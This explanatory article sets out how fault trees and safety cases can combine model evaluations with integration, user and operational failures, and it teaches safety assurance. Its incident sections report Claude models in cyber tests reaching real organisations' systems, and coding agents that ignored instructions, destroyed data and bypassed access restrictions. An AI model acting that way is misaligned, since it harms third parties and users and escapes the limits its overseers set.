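# Combining model evaluations, deployment failures and user errors in one AI safety case

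## What are a model evaluation, a fault tree and a safety case?

A safety case is an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Some industries call it an assurance case. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore installations write safety cases to obtain a licence, and in recent years researchers, governments and AI developers have discussed writing them for AI systems.

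The first evidence available for an AI product is usually a model evaluation, a test of an AI model's own behaviour or capability that the developer runs outside the setting where people will use the model. Failures can also arise outside the model. An integration failure is a fault in whatever connects the model to the rest of the system, such as software that feeds the model last week's data. A user error is an action or omission by a user that leads to a result neither the user nor the maker intended, such as misreading a correct answer and acting on the misreading. An operational failure is a failure by whoever runs the system, such as leaving a safeguard switched off or an alert unanswered. To work out how such failures combine, safety engineers use the fault tree, a tool much older than AI evaluations. It is a diagram that works back from one unwanted event to the combinations of failures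 that could cause it.

### What an evaluation result is about

Suppose a developer asks a language model 1,000 questions about train timetables, and a grader marks 970 of the answers right. The result is that this grader accepted 970 of the answers this version of the model gave to these 1,000 questions, with this prompt and these settings. Shortening that to "the model is 97 per cent accurate" leaves out the model version, prompt, settings, questions and grader.

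If a developer retrains the model, the old score does not apply to the new version. If all the questions concerned weekday trains, the score does not show how well the model handles public holidays, when travellers may need help most. A system's operational profile, as engineers call it, is the mix of users, tasks and inputs it meets in real use, with their frequencies. A test set may not resemble it. The grader matters as much, and may be a person with an answer key, a program that compares text, or another model. A grader that accepts every right answer and half of the wrong ones would turn 940 right answers out of 1,000 into a score of 970.

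An evaluation score is of little use without a record of how the developer got it. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) sketch what a safety case for a highly capable general-purpose model might contain, including an evaluation report with the method, the results and the script that ran the test. They also want reviewers to reproduce some of the evaluations.

### Hazard, hazardous situation, harm and risk

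A wrong timetable answer doesn't hurt anyone by itself. Safety engineers use four terms for the stages between a fault and an injury, and an example from a kitchen shows how they differ.

A pan of boiling water is a hazard, meaning a potential source of harm, even when the kitchen is empty. A hazardous situation begins when somebody is exposed to the hazard, for example when a small child walks in while the pan's handle sticks out over the edge of the stove. Harm is the injury, in this case a scald. Risk combines the likelihood of the harm with its severity. If the hazardous situation arises at one dinner in 50, and the child pulls the pan down on one such occasion in 200, the likelihood of a scald is about one in 10,000 dinners.

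Turning the handle inward does not change the hazard, but it makes the hazardous situation rarer. A gate across the kitchen door does the same. The gate is a barrier, a check or safeguard that must also fail before an error causes harm. Some risk remains even with both measures, because people sometimes leave gates open. Engineers call this the residual risk.

A model evaluation counts wrong outputs, which come near the start of this chain and are at most hazards. How often a wrong output reaches a person who acts on it, and what happens then, depends on everything around the model.

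### The fault tree

Before drawing a fault tree, the analyst has to decide what belongs to the system. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), a text for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, explains this choice with a desk telephone. The boundary can be drawn closely around the telephone if the problem is that nobody hears the bell from the far end of the house, but it has to include the lines outside if the problem is static. A developer who runs a model evaluation has drawn the boundary around the model alone. An analyst who wants to include data feeds and users in the tree must draw a wider boundary.

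To build a fault tree, the analyst names one unwanted outcome, called the top event, and asks what could immediately cause it. The analyst then asks the same of each cause, stopping at failures that need no further breakdown, which are called basic events. If the aim is to calculate a probability, Vesely and colleagues advise stopping where failure data exist. Gates connect each event to its causes. An OR gate means that any one of the causes is enough to produce the event, and an AND gate means that all of them must occur.

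Take a fuel tank that fills from a pipeline. When the fuel reaches a high mark, two alarms should sound in a control room. An attendant who hears either alarm can stop the flow by closing either of two valves, which sit one behind the other on the inlet pipe. The top event is that the tank overflows once the fuel has reached the mark. Leaving the attendant out for the moment, the tree looks like this:

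- The tank overflows (OR gate)
  - No alarm sounds (AND gate)
    - Alarm A fails
    - Alarm B fails
  - Neither valve closes (AND gate)
    - Valve 1 sticks open
    - Valve 2 sticks open

For an AND gate with two inputs of probability p1 and p2, the probability of the output is

P = p1 × p2

For an OR gate it is easier to start from the good outcome. The output fails to occur only if both inputs fail to occur, which has probability (1 − p1)(1 − p2), so

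P = 1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)

Both formulas assume that the failures are independent. A common-cause failure, such as the loss of a power supply that both alarms share, violates this assumption and can make the true probability far higher than the product.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each alarm fails on 2 in 100 of the occasions that call for it, and each valve sticks on 1 in 100. The probability that both alarms fail is 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, and the probability that both valves stick is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The OR gate gives 1 − (0.9996 × 0.9999), which is about 0.0005, or one overflow for every 2,000 times the fuel reaches the mark.

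The tree also shows the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events that are enough to cause the top event. This tree has two: {alarm A, alarm B} and {valve 1, valve 2}. The combination {alarm A, alarm B, valve 1} would also cause an overflow, but it is not minimal, because the two alarm failures are enough on their own. To estimate the probability of the top event, analysts usually multiply the probabilities within each minimal cut set and add up the products. According to Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, NASA's revision of the 1981 text, this estimate is accurate to within about 10 per cent when the basic events have probabilities below 0.1. Using a plain sum for an OR gate can only overestimate the probability.

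Rewire the tank. Alarm A now closes valve 1 automatically and does nothing else, and alarm B does the same for valve 2. An overflow needs both pairs to fail, and a pair fails if either its alarm or its valve does. Each pair therefore fails with probability 1 − (0.98 × 0.99) = 0.0298, and both fail with probability 0.0298 × 0.0298, about 0.0009. There are now four minimal cut sets:

- {alarm A, alarm B}
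- {alarm A, valve 2}
- {valve 1, alarm B}
- {valve 1, valve 2}

Overflow has become nearly twice as likely, even though the four parts are as reliable as before. Testing the alarms and the valves separately would not have revealed this.

But only the first layout needs an attendant. Suppose the attendant fails to respond on 3 occasions in 1,000. That failure goes directly under the top OR gate and is a minimal cut set by itself. It raises the first layout's total to about 0.0035, roughly four times the automatic layout's, so including the attendant reverses the ranking of the two designs. Stamatelatos and colleagues treat human and software errors as ordinary entries in the tree, alongside broken hardware, and note that single-event cut sets are often weak links.

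Stamatelatos and colleagues note that a fault tree covers only one top event and the causes of it that the analyst considers realistic. The arithmetic doesn't reveal whether a branch is missing. They call a calculated top-event probability of one in a billion or less fictitious, because it usually means that the analyst has overlooked the likelier ways for the event to happen.

### The safety case

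A fault tree gives 0.0009 for the automatic tank. The safety case covers whether that figure is good enough and whether anyone should believe it. Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four components, which the tank can illustrate.

| Component | What it has to supply | For the automatic fuel tank (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | What "safe enough" means | The tank overflows on fewer than 1 in 1,000 occasions when the fuel reaches the high mark |
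| Argument | Why the evidence shows that the system meets the objective | Overflow needs one of four combinations of failures, and their probabilities add up to less than the limit |
| Evidence | Observable facts that support the claims | Test records for alarms and valves; the fault tree |
| Scope | The conditions under which the case holds | This pipeline, this fuel, a monthly test of both alarms |

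The objective serves as an acceptance criterion, the stated level or test of risk that the system must meet for approval. It concerns an outcome, that the system is safe enough. Buhl and colleagues do not accept a claim about the product, such as "the alarms comply with the standard", or about the process, such as "we tested the alarms thoroughly", as a substitute. They also consider the system unsafe until the argument convinces a reviewer otherwise. Typically the developer writes the case, an internal or outside reviewer examines it, and a board or a regulator decides.

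Buhl and colleagues' AI example has the same parts at a different scale. It defines unacceptable risk as an annual probability of at least one in ten million of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The argument is that the model lacks the capabilities to cause such an event, and evaluations supply much of the evidence. The scope includes an expiry condition, under which further training beyond a set amount requires a new case. They offer the example as an illustration and do not claim that such a case would be sound.

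Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram, and two notations are common. One is the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), whose rules the Safety-Critical Systems Club publishes in the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). Rectangles hold claims, called goals. Parallelograms hold strategies, which are the reasoning that connects a goal to the goals beneath it. Circles hold solutions, which are references to evidence. Lines with solid arrowheads show support, and lines with hollow arrowheads attach context, assumptions and justifications. A goal may not support itself, directly or indirectly.

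For the tank, the top rectangle would read "Overflow happens on fewer than 1 in 1,000 occasions", with the pipeline and the fuel attached as context. The strategy would be to argue over every minimal cut set. Each set would have its own goal below the strategy, and circles at the bottom would represent the alarm and valve records. An oval marked A would state the assumption that the parts fail independently, so that readers can see it and challenge it.

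The other notation is Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), from the British safety consultancy Adelard. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* defines a claim as a statement that can be assessed as true or false, such as "Unit testing is complete". Subclaims or evidence support each claim, and an argument node explains how. Adelard's definitions, as they appear in NASA's *Claim-Argument-Evidence Notation Arguments*, make that node optional but recommend it. The tank diagram would look much the same in CAE, except that the context has no shape of its own and goes into the wording of the claim. The word "argument" can confuse readers because it means the single step that justifies a claim in CAE but the whole hierarchy in GSN.

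A diagram shows reviewers where they can challenge the argument, but SCSC state that using the notation does not establish that the argument is true. Suppose a reviewer learns that the valve tests used water, and that in fuel the valves stick 2 times in 100. This is a defeater, a reason to doubt a claim, its evidence or the step between them. With the new figure, each alarm-and-valve pair fails with probability 0.0396, the probability of overflow is about 0.0016, and the top claim is false. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly think safety cases are effective, but that there is little empirical evidence either way and critics see them as a source of false assurance.

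### Origins

Rausand (2005) traces the first use of fault trees to Bell Telephone Laboratories, which in 1962 analysed the launch control system of the American Minuteman missile. Boeing then improved the technique, and a large study of reactor safety extended it. According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, the Minuteman analysis needed only three trees, one each for an inadvertent programmed launch, an accidental motor ignition and a faulty launch. Safety cases have a separate origin. In energy, petrochemicals and transport, assurance had meant following design rules. Buhl and colleagues recount that after a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that such rules did not lead developers to assess the safety of the whole system. Some regulators, including those for nuclear and offshore facilities, now require an approved safety case before they license a facility.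 Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) was developed at the University of York in the early 1990s.

### How the three fit together

A safety case can use a fault tree as evidence, and the fault tree can use the results of a model evaluation. SCSC's example of a solution, the circle at the bottom of a GSN diagram, is a fault tree for a hazard. The tree needs evidence for its basic events. In an AI product, one of these might be "the model gives a wrong answer", and a model evaluation can provide evidence about that event. Evidence about the others has to come from logs, incident reports and studies of users. The safety case's top claim may include a number. Rushby (2024), in a summary of a method for writing assurance cases, gives the example of a probability of failure on demand below one in 10,000.

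With this arrangement, a reader can trace how a change to the model affects the safety claim. When the developer replaces the model, the evaluation of the old version no longer supports the probability assigned to the basic event. The probability of the top event and the claim of acceptable safety then depend on a figure for a model that is no longer in the product, even if the alarms, data feeds and users' instructions have not changed. A better evaluation score lowers the probability of only those cut sets that contain the model's error. If most of the risk comes from users misreading correct answers, a perfect score would barely reduce the total risk.

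## Why do systems fail when their model has passed its tests?

A product can fail even when its model has passed its tests, because failures have four sources: the model, the integration, the user and the operation.

Suppose a railway builds the timetable model into an app, and a traveller misses the last train home. Any of the four could be the cause:

| Source | What went wrong | What would have prevented it |
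|---|---|---|
| Model | The model answers 23:40, although the timetable it received has 23:10 | A more accurate model |
| Integration | The app supplies last month's timetable, and the model reads it correctly | A check on the date of the data |
| User | The traveller asks about Saturday but means the train after midnight, which runs on Sunday | A question back to the traveller |
| Operation | Staff turned off cancellation alerts during maintenance and forgot to turn them on again | A checklist after maintenance |

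A model evaluation would reveal only the first fault. But a fault doesn't have to be fixed where it occurs. For example, the model would prevent a user error if it asked which night the traveller meant.

### User error: the Oxford trial of medical advice

Bean, Payne and colleagues studied how users interact with a model in a randomised experiment at Oxford (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, *Nature Medicine*, 2026). Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache. They revised each one until they agreed on the right course of action, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

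The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups consulted a language model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was an internet search or their own knowledge. Each participant worked through one or two scenarios, chose a course of action and named the conditions behind the choice. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios to the models without a user in between.

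| Who answered | Named at least one relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of these models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group, which had no model, chose the right course of action about as often as the people with one. But the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, even though the model itself could name one more than nine times in ten.

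The transcripts show that some users left out facts the model needed. In a sample of 30 conversations, users began 16 with only part of the relevant information and supplied more later in 7 of those, sometimes because the model asked. Across all conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition 66 to 73 per cent of the time, well below their scores when tested without users. Users also missed correct suggestions that the models gave. The models suggested about two conditions per conversation on average, and 34 per cent of these were correct. The users' final lists were 39 per cent correct, so users picked out the correct suggestions hardly better than chance.

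Users did not cause all of these failures. In one model failure, two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and the model told one of them to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The experiment also had an integration failure when the connection to the models timed out, and the researchers had to replace 98 participants who never got an answer.

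Bean and colleagues checked whether two tests without human participants could have predicted the users' poor results. First, they scored the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80 per cent on the questions while its users scored below 20 per cent on the matching scenario. Second, they had a language model play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 61 per cent of conversations, but their scores on that task had no relationship to those of real people on the same scenarios. Their results were also too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did.

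The participants were healthy people acting out a scenario, and someone with a real headache might describe it better, or might panic and describe it worse. The models date from 2024, and developers have since released much stronger ones.

### Integration failure: three bugs at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that faults in the software and servers that run its Claude models caused some users to get worse answers than usual in August and early September 2025.

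One bug sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers that engineers had configured for an upcoming version that could process much longer texts. At first it affected 0.8 per cent of requests. On 29 August a routine change in how traffic was distributed made the bug more common, and in the worst hour it affected 16 per cent. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first, so one user could get a series of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

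Another bug was a wrong setting on one type of chip. A language model writes its answer in small pieces of text called tokens, and it calculates a probability for each possible token before choosing the next one. The wrong setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense. As a result, some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code contained obvious errors.

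The remaining bug also affected the choice of tokens. To save time, the software used a shortcut to find the most probable candidates, but under certain conditions the shortcut returned completely wrong ones. The fault was in the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip. A workaround from December 2024 had accidentally hidden this fault. Engineers removed the workaround in August 2025 because they believed they had solved the problem it was meant to address. The bug was hard to reproduce because it could appear or disappear depending on whether a debugging tool was running.

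Anthropic had benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and trial releases to small groups, and still learned of the problems from its users. According to Anthropic, Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a damaged answer could still pass, and the evaluations were noisy. If the first bug affected 8 questions in a test of 1,000 and turned all 8 answers from right to wrong, the score would fall by 0.8 percentage points, which is easy to mistake for chance. It also says that each bug had different symptoms on different platforms, and that privacy rules limited which conversations its engineers could read. Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve its customers, where a routing error can show up.

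The wrong chip setting could equally count as an operational failure, since the boundary between the two sources is not sharp. Including the event in the fault tree matters more than which heading it is listed under.

### Operational failure: a test environment with an open connection

People can also make mistakes when they set up and run a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes exercises that measure how well a model can attack computer systems. The targets were fictional and the model was told it had no internet access, but the machines were online. Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment, had misunderstood each other, and neither knew about the connection. In six test runs, Claude models gained access to real systems belonging to three organisations.

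In a fault tree, the harm sits under an AND gate. Without the open connection, the same behaviour would have stayed inside the exercise, and even with it, a model that stopped at the first sign of a real target would have done far less damage. The newest of the three models did stop when it concluded that its target was real, though later than Anthropic would have liked. Anthropic warns that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison of its models.

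Other barriers were missing too. Anthropic runs such tests without the filters and monitoring it adds to released models, because it wants to measure what the model itself can do. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. Nobody had checked every route to the internet beforehand or watched the logs as the tests ran. The earliest incident happened in April, but Anthropic didn't find it until late July.

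This gives a minimal cut set with four members: the open connection, the absent filters, the absent monitoring and the model's conduct. This combination was more likely than it sounds, because the first three were present in every run with that setup and the outcome depended only on the model's conduct.

Anthropic judges the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a failure of the model to pursue the aims its makers intended. The company has an interest in that conclusion, and its own account only partly supports it, because the harm required both the open connection and the model's behaviour.

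### What incident counts can and cannot show

Three cases prove that such failures occur but give little indication of how common they are. A larger collection exists for coding agents, which are programs in which a language model edits files and runs commands for a developer. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) searched 16,586 issues, the public problem reports that users file on the code-sharing site GitHub. A vote among three language models cut these to 789, and human annotators confirmed 547 as safety failures. The researchers drew up a list of 33 types of risk from these incidents and 185 research papers.

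In the most frequent type, with 221 incidents, an agent disregarded an explicit instruction or constraint. In 134 incidents an agent destroyed code or data, and in 100 it bypassed an access restriction. An incident could count under several types. The annotators rated 326 of the 547 incidents as high or critical severity. In one of them, a developer asked for cloud services for a small dataset, and the agent chose a database that cost $375 a month. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for something that should have cost about $30. A spending limit would have kept the loss small despite the agent's bad choice.

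These figures can't show how failures divide among the four sources. Al Hasan and Biswas left out six agent frameworks because their reports were mostly about usage problems and faults in the tools, and they removed setup errors from the rest. The counts therefore exclude much of what would be user error or integration failure. For 15 incidents, they tried to separate the model from the software around it, and attributed 9 to the model and 6 to the software, but that sample is too small to generalize from.

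The figures also do not give a failure rate. The 547 failures are 3.3 per cent of the reports, but nobody knows how many tasks the agents completed without a report. Over 65 per cent of the incidents occurred during bug fixing or setup and configuration. This could be because these tasks are dangerous, or because developers mostly use agents for them. For example, if there were 300 failures in 30 million bug fixes and 50 failures in 1 million documentation tasks (invented numbers), a documentation task would be five times as likely to fail, even though bug fixing had six times as many incidents.

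Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge that they cannot estimate the probability of failure per task, yet they conclude that letting an agent alter a codebase makes a serious breakdown significantly more likely. That may well be true, but their data can't establish it. Comparisons over time have the same weakness. Monthly failure labels roughly doubled from June to July 2025, but the number of users may have doubled too.

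Anthropic's review of its cyber evaluations covered 141,006 runs in which the model could have reached the internet, and 6 of them led to the incidents, a rate of about 1 in 23,500. That rate is for hacking exercises without the usual safeguards, and it would not carry over to customers who use the released product for their own work.

Vinay (2025), in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, worked from the research literature and lists 15 failure modes in three groups of five:

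- Reasoning failures arise inside the model, for instance when it invents a fact or contradicts itself.
- Input and context failures include ambiguous questions, hidden instructions that an attacker plants in a text, and the loss of the early part of a long conversation.
- System and operational failures include broken tools, answers that violate a company's business rules, and cost savings that lower accuracy without setting off an alert.

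Two thirds of the failure modes lie outside the reasoning group, but the share of actual failures outside it could be different, because the list has no incident counts and one common mode can cause more trouble than ten rare ones. The list includes ambiguous questions, but it has no entry for the Oxford users' mistake of receiving a correct suggestion and failing to use it. The nearest entry is overconfidence, where people skip their checks because the text is worded confidently.

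Collections of incidents are most useful for finding branches missing from a fault tree, since one confirmed incident is enough to show that a branch belongs. Al Hasan and Biswas found destructive operations in 134 incidents but in none of the 185 research papers, so an analyst who built a fault tree from the papers alone would have missed them.

### Would a better model absorb these errors?

The problem may shrink as models improve. A better model might ask about the headache when a patient hasn't said how suddenly it began, or question a timetable with last month's date on it. Some evidence supports this. Several of the Oxford users added missing symptoms after the model asked a question, Claude recovered from many of the errors that the three bugs introduced, and the newest model in the misconfigured tests was the one that stopped. Al Hasan and Biswas also report that cases of agents losing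 track of earlier context fell from 22 in September 2025 to 5 in January 2026. They think models that can take in longer texts may be the reason, but can't confirm it.

Better questioning could have solved only part of the problem in Oxford. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69 per cent of conversations on average, but under 34.5 per cent of users' final answers contained one, so users took up about half of what they were offered at best. If perfect questioning had raised the 69 per cent to the 95 per cent that the models reached alone, and users had still taken up half, about 48 per cent of final answers would have contained a relevant condition. That would be a real improvement, but users would still have missed half of the relevant conditions the models mentioned. To recover the rest, the model would have to present its answer so that people act on it, for example by naming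 the most likely condition first and explaining why. Future models may get better at this, but an exam score can't show whether they have.

Asking for missing facts works only when the model can see that something is missing. The wrong person's patient record can be complete and plausible, which gives the model no reason to ask. In the misconfigured tests, the models were falsely told that there was no internet access. One noticed signs that this was wrong, but then reasoned its way back to believing it.

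Some faults also take effect after the model has run. The compiler bug that discarded the most probable token would have discarded a better model's best choice too. A stronger model might recover a few words later, which would help the user. But such recovery is also part of the reason Anthropic's evaluations missed the bugs, so it can leave a fault undetected for longer. People also tend to check a system less when it is nearly always right, a habit known as automation bias, which makes them less likely to catch its rare errors.

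So better models should reduce failures where the user has the missing fact and can supply it when asked. There is much less reason to expect this where the input is wrong but plausible, or where the fault occurs after the model produces its output. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether newer models' higher scores will carry over to real users. Finding out would require repeating the experiment with current models and human participants, because simulated patients did much better than real people.

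## How is a fault tree drawn for a system that contains a language model?

An analyst draws the fault tree the same way as the fuel tank's, with the model as one possible cause among several. The example here is an assistant that drafts drug doses for children in a hospital. The assistant and hospital are fictional, and all figures about them are illustrative.

The assistant fetches the child's details from the hospital record, and a nurse types in the child's weight. A language model uses these to draft a dose. A rule-based checker, an ordinary program with fixed limits for each drug, then tests the draft. Finally, a clinician reads the draft and approves or rejects it.

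### From the top event to the basic events

The top event is a harmful dose reaching the child. The hospital has to define "harmful", because an event in a fault tree either happens or doesn't, while a dose can be wrong by any amount. *HySAFE-AI* (Pitale, Frtunikj and colleagues, 2025), a study of self-driving software at the chip maker Nvidia, names this mismatch as one limit of fault trees for AI. The hospital could set a threshold for each drug, such as 50 per cent above or below the right dose for a mild painkiller and 10 per cent for a heart drug.

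Whoever draws the tree also has to decide where the system ends. This tree ends at the clinician's approval, so it doesn't include a nurse later drawing up the wrong volume at the bedside.

A harmful dose gets through only if the draft contains one, the checker fails to stop it and the clinician misses it. These conditions go under an AND gate, and the analyst then asks what could cause each of them:

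- A harmful dose reaches the child (AND gate)
  - The draft contains a harmful dose (OR gate)
    - M: the model writes a harmful dose from correct data
    - I: the data feed drops part of the record, such as a test result that shows weak kidneys
    - U: the nurse types a wrong weight
  - The checker does not stop it (OR gate)
    - C: the checker is running but misses the error
    - O: the checker is off or out of date
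  - R: the clinician misses the error

In one line, the tree is

(M or I or U) and (C or O) and R

Each minimal cut set takes one event from each bracket and adds R, which gives 3 × 2 = 6 sets:

- {M, C, R}
- {M, O, R}
- {I, C, R}
- {I, O, R}
- {U, C, R}
- {U, O, R}

A perfect model would remove the two sets that contain M and leave the other four. R is in all six, so a harmful draft reaches the child only if the clinician misses it. How much each set matters depends on the probabilities, which the diagram alone does not show.

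Each of the six events needs its own kind of evidence:

| Event | Test or record that can inform it |
|---|---|
| M | A model evaluation on complete, correct cases, with pharmacists as graders |
| I | A comparison of the hospital record with what actually reaches the model |
| U | An audit of typed weights against a second weighing |
| C | A test of the checker on drafts with planted errors |
| O | Configuration logs and the dates of rule updates |
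| R | A study of clinicians who review drafts, some with planted errors |

The wording of M determines which test cases belong in the evaluation. If some test cases lack kidney results, the score includes errors caused by missing data as well as the model's own errors, and the tree counts event I twice.

### Finding the events

Before drawing the tree, the analyst has to know that data feeds drop entries and that staff switch checkers off. Safety engineers have several methods for finding such events.

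One is failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which works from the bottom up, according to *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025). The analyst takes the known ways a part can fail and investigates what each would do to the whole system. For example, the data feed could drop an entry, which would lead to a dose suited to a child with healthy kidneys. The checker could use an old table of limits. An FMEA of the hospital assistant would therefore probably find I and O.

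Analysts often score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores. For a driving model that identifies obstacles that aren't there, Pitale and colleagues get 9 × 6 × 3 = 162. They then add a monitor that flags uncertain predictions and lower the detection score from 3 to 1, which reduces the product to 54. Because the scores come from expert judgement, this reduction reflects an opinion that the monitor will work. The product also isn't a probability, so it can't be used in a fault tree.

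A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) starts from how the system should work and asks what would follow from a deviation. A team usually applies a list of guide words to everything that flows through the system. For the child's weight, the results might look like this:

| Guide word | Deviation | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| No | The nurse leaves the field empty | The model guesses a weight from the child's age |
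| More | The nurse types 41 kg for a child of 14 kg | The dose is nearly three times too high |
| Other than | The nurse types pounds in the field for kilograms | The dose is 2.2 times too high |
| Late | The weight is six months old | The dose is too low for a baby who has doubled in weight |

All four belong under U or close to it. If the team traced the weight further, they would also notice that the checker uses it to calculate its limits, so the checker can pass a dose that is wrong because of the weight.

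In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the analyst diagrams who or what controls each process, what instructions they give and what feedback they receive, then asks when an instruction would be unsafe. In the hospital, the clinician controls the treatment by approving or rejecting drafts, and approving a harmful one is an unsafe control action. The analyst then asks why a competent clinician would do that. Thomas (2025), in *Developing STPA Scenarios*, lists possible causes, including mistaken beliefs about the process, missing or delayed feedback, and conflicting instructions from elsewhere.

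Suppose the screen shows a red warning only when the checker flags a problem. If the checker is off, no warning appears, and the clinician assumes that the draft has passed. FMEA would reveal that the checker can be off. STPA also reveals that the missing warning misleads the clinician, which makes R more likely whenever O has happened.

### Ready-made hazards for language models

Charnetzki and Pomales (2025), in *Hazard Analysis for RAG-LLM Systems*, point out that even experts find it hard to list hazards from a blank page. At MITRE, a US research organisation, they applied STPA to retrieval-based language models, which search a set of documents and answer from what they find. The hospital assistant does something similar with the child's record. They arrived at six scenarios:

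- A malicious user gets the system to produce malicious content.
- A user puts the system to an unauthorised use.
- A harmless prompt leads to unacceptable content.
- Poor output goes undetected.
- The user can't correct poor output.
- The user relies on the system too much or too little.

The hospital's tree mostly covers poor output that nobody detects. Charnetzki and Pomales rate that scenario high for both technical risk and impact in their fictional example, an assistant for business analysts. But some of the other scenarios expose gaps in the tree. In the tree, a clinician who notices a harmful dose can stop it, but the software might send the order to the ward while the clinician is still typing a correction. A clinician who trusts the assistant too little might also reject a correct draft and write a harmful dose by hand. The hospital could add an event for orders that nobody can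 stop. It could exclude handwritten doses by limiting the top event to doses that begin as drafts, as long as somebody examines the handwritten ones separately.

Charnetzki and Pomales also match the scenarios with tests at four levels: the model, its components, the combined capability, and the whole system with its users. One component test, context recall, measures how much of the relevant material the search finds, and could help reveal dropped entries in the hospital. Only three of the six scenarios have a test at the model level. The only tests listed for users who can't correct poor output, or who trust the system too much or too little, are tests with users. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) also adapts STPA to AI products that connect a model to datasets, other models and user interfaces.

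### When nothing is broken but the model is not good enough

"Fault" is an odd word for M because a model that writes a harmful dose may be running exactly as its developers built it. Car engineers treat harm without a malfunction as a separate subject, the safety of the intended function, which McDermid and colleagues describe as the question of whether a system is safe when it operates as intended.

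Component fault and deficiency trees include both ordinary failures and deficiencies. A deficiency is a weakness combined with the condition that triggers it. Zeller's Siemens case study, *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning*, gives each component its own small tree and joins these into a tree for the whole system.

For M, the weakness might be that the model calculates badly for very premature babies, and the trigger would be the arrival of such a baby. The weakness is always present, so how often M occurs depends on the hospital's operational profile, here the share of very premature babies among its patients. C would also be a deficiency if the checker had no limit for a new drug, but it would be an ordinary failure if staff forgot to switch the checker back on.

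Zeller tried the method on a small rover that brakes automatically to avoid collisions. The rover measures distances with ultrasonic sensors and detects pedestrians in camera images with a neural network. He reports that the minimal cut sets show where safeguards are missing. However, he could not assign probabilities to deficiencies. He suggests that Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how the probability of one event depends on others, might solve this.

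Pitale and colleagues divide a driving model into blocks, such as one that predicts movement and one that plans the car's path, because an ordinary fault tree would show the whole model as a single node. They also describe AI errors in the older vocabulary of FMEA. For example, they call detecting a pedestrian who isn't there an "incorrect value", and failing to recognise e-scooters because the training data is old a "missing value".

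This requires knowledge of the model's architecture, which a hospital that rents its model from a developer probably doesn't have. The hospital can still divide M by the type of error in the drafts, such as tenfold errors, adult doses and ignored allergies. This division shows which errors the checker should be able to catch, although it doesn't explain why the model makes them.

Pitale and colleagues also add monitors that reject doubtful or physically impossible driving plans. These monitors are barriers, like the checker and the clinician in the hospital. They take up computing time, which Pitale and colleagues acknowledge could be a problem in a moving car.

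### The Therac-25

The fault tree that Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) drew for its Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, left out software errors. Eleven of the machines were in use in the United States and Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six known accidents involved massive overdoses, and patients died or were seriously injured. A typical treatment was about 200 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation. The physicist at the first patient's hospital estimated that the patient had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads.

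*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) examines AECL's March 1983 fault tree for the Therac-25. AECL assumed that extensive testing had reduced programming errors, and it excluded any that remained. The tree apparently included only computer errors caused by faulty hardware or random disturbances such as electromagnetic noise. AECL assigned a probability of one in 100 billion to "Computer selects wrong energy" and four in a billion to "Computer selects wrong mode", without justifying either figure.

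The software did contain errors. It ran several tasks at once, and these shared memory without proper coordination, so the result could depend on which task finished first (a race condition). Leveson and Turner conclude that race conditions played an important part in the accidents, and Feitelson, in lecture slides on their paper, traces them to the way the machine read the operator's input.

An older model, the Therac-20, had related software problems but injured nobody, because it also had hardware interlocks, physical safeguards that work independently of the computer. A software error could cause harm only if an interlock also failed. AECL replaced many of these interlocks with software checks in the Therac-25, so a software error alone could be enough to cause harm.

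After the second overdose, in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL suspected a faulty switch, although it couldn't reproduce the fault. It changed the design and claimed that this made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. Three months later, in December 1985, a modified machine overdosed a patient in Yakima, Washington. Leveson and Turner think that software had probably caused the Hamilton accident too. If so, AECL had improved one branch of its fault tree, but the overdoses came from a cause that the tree did not include.

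The operators could do little to prevent harm. Error messages were cryptic, and they were so common that one operator testified she had become insensitive to them. In Hamilton, the display showed that the patient had received no dose, so the operator followed standard practice and pressed the key to continue, doing so several times.

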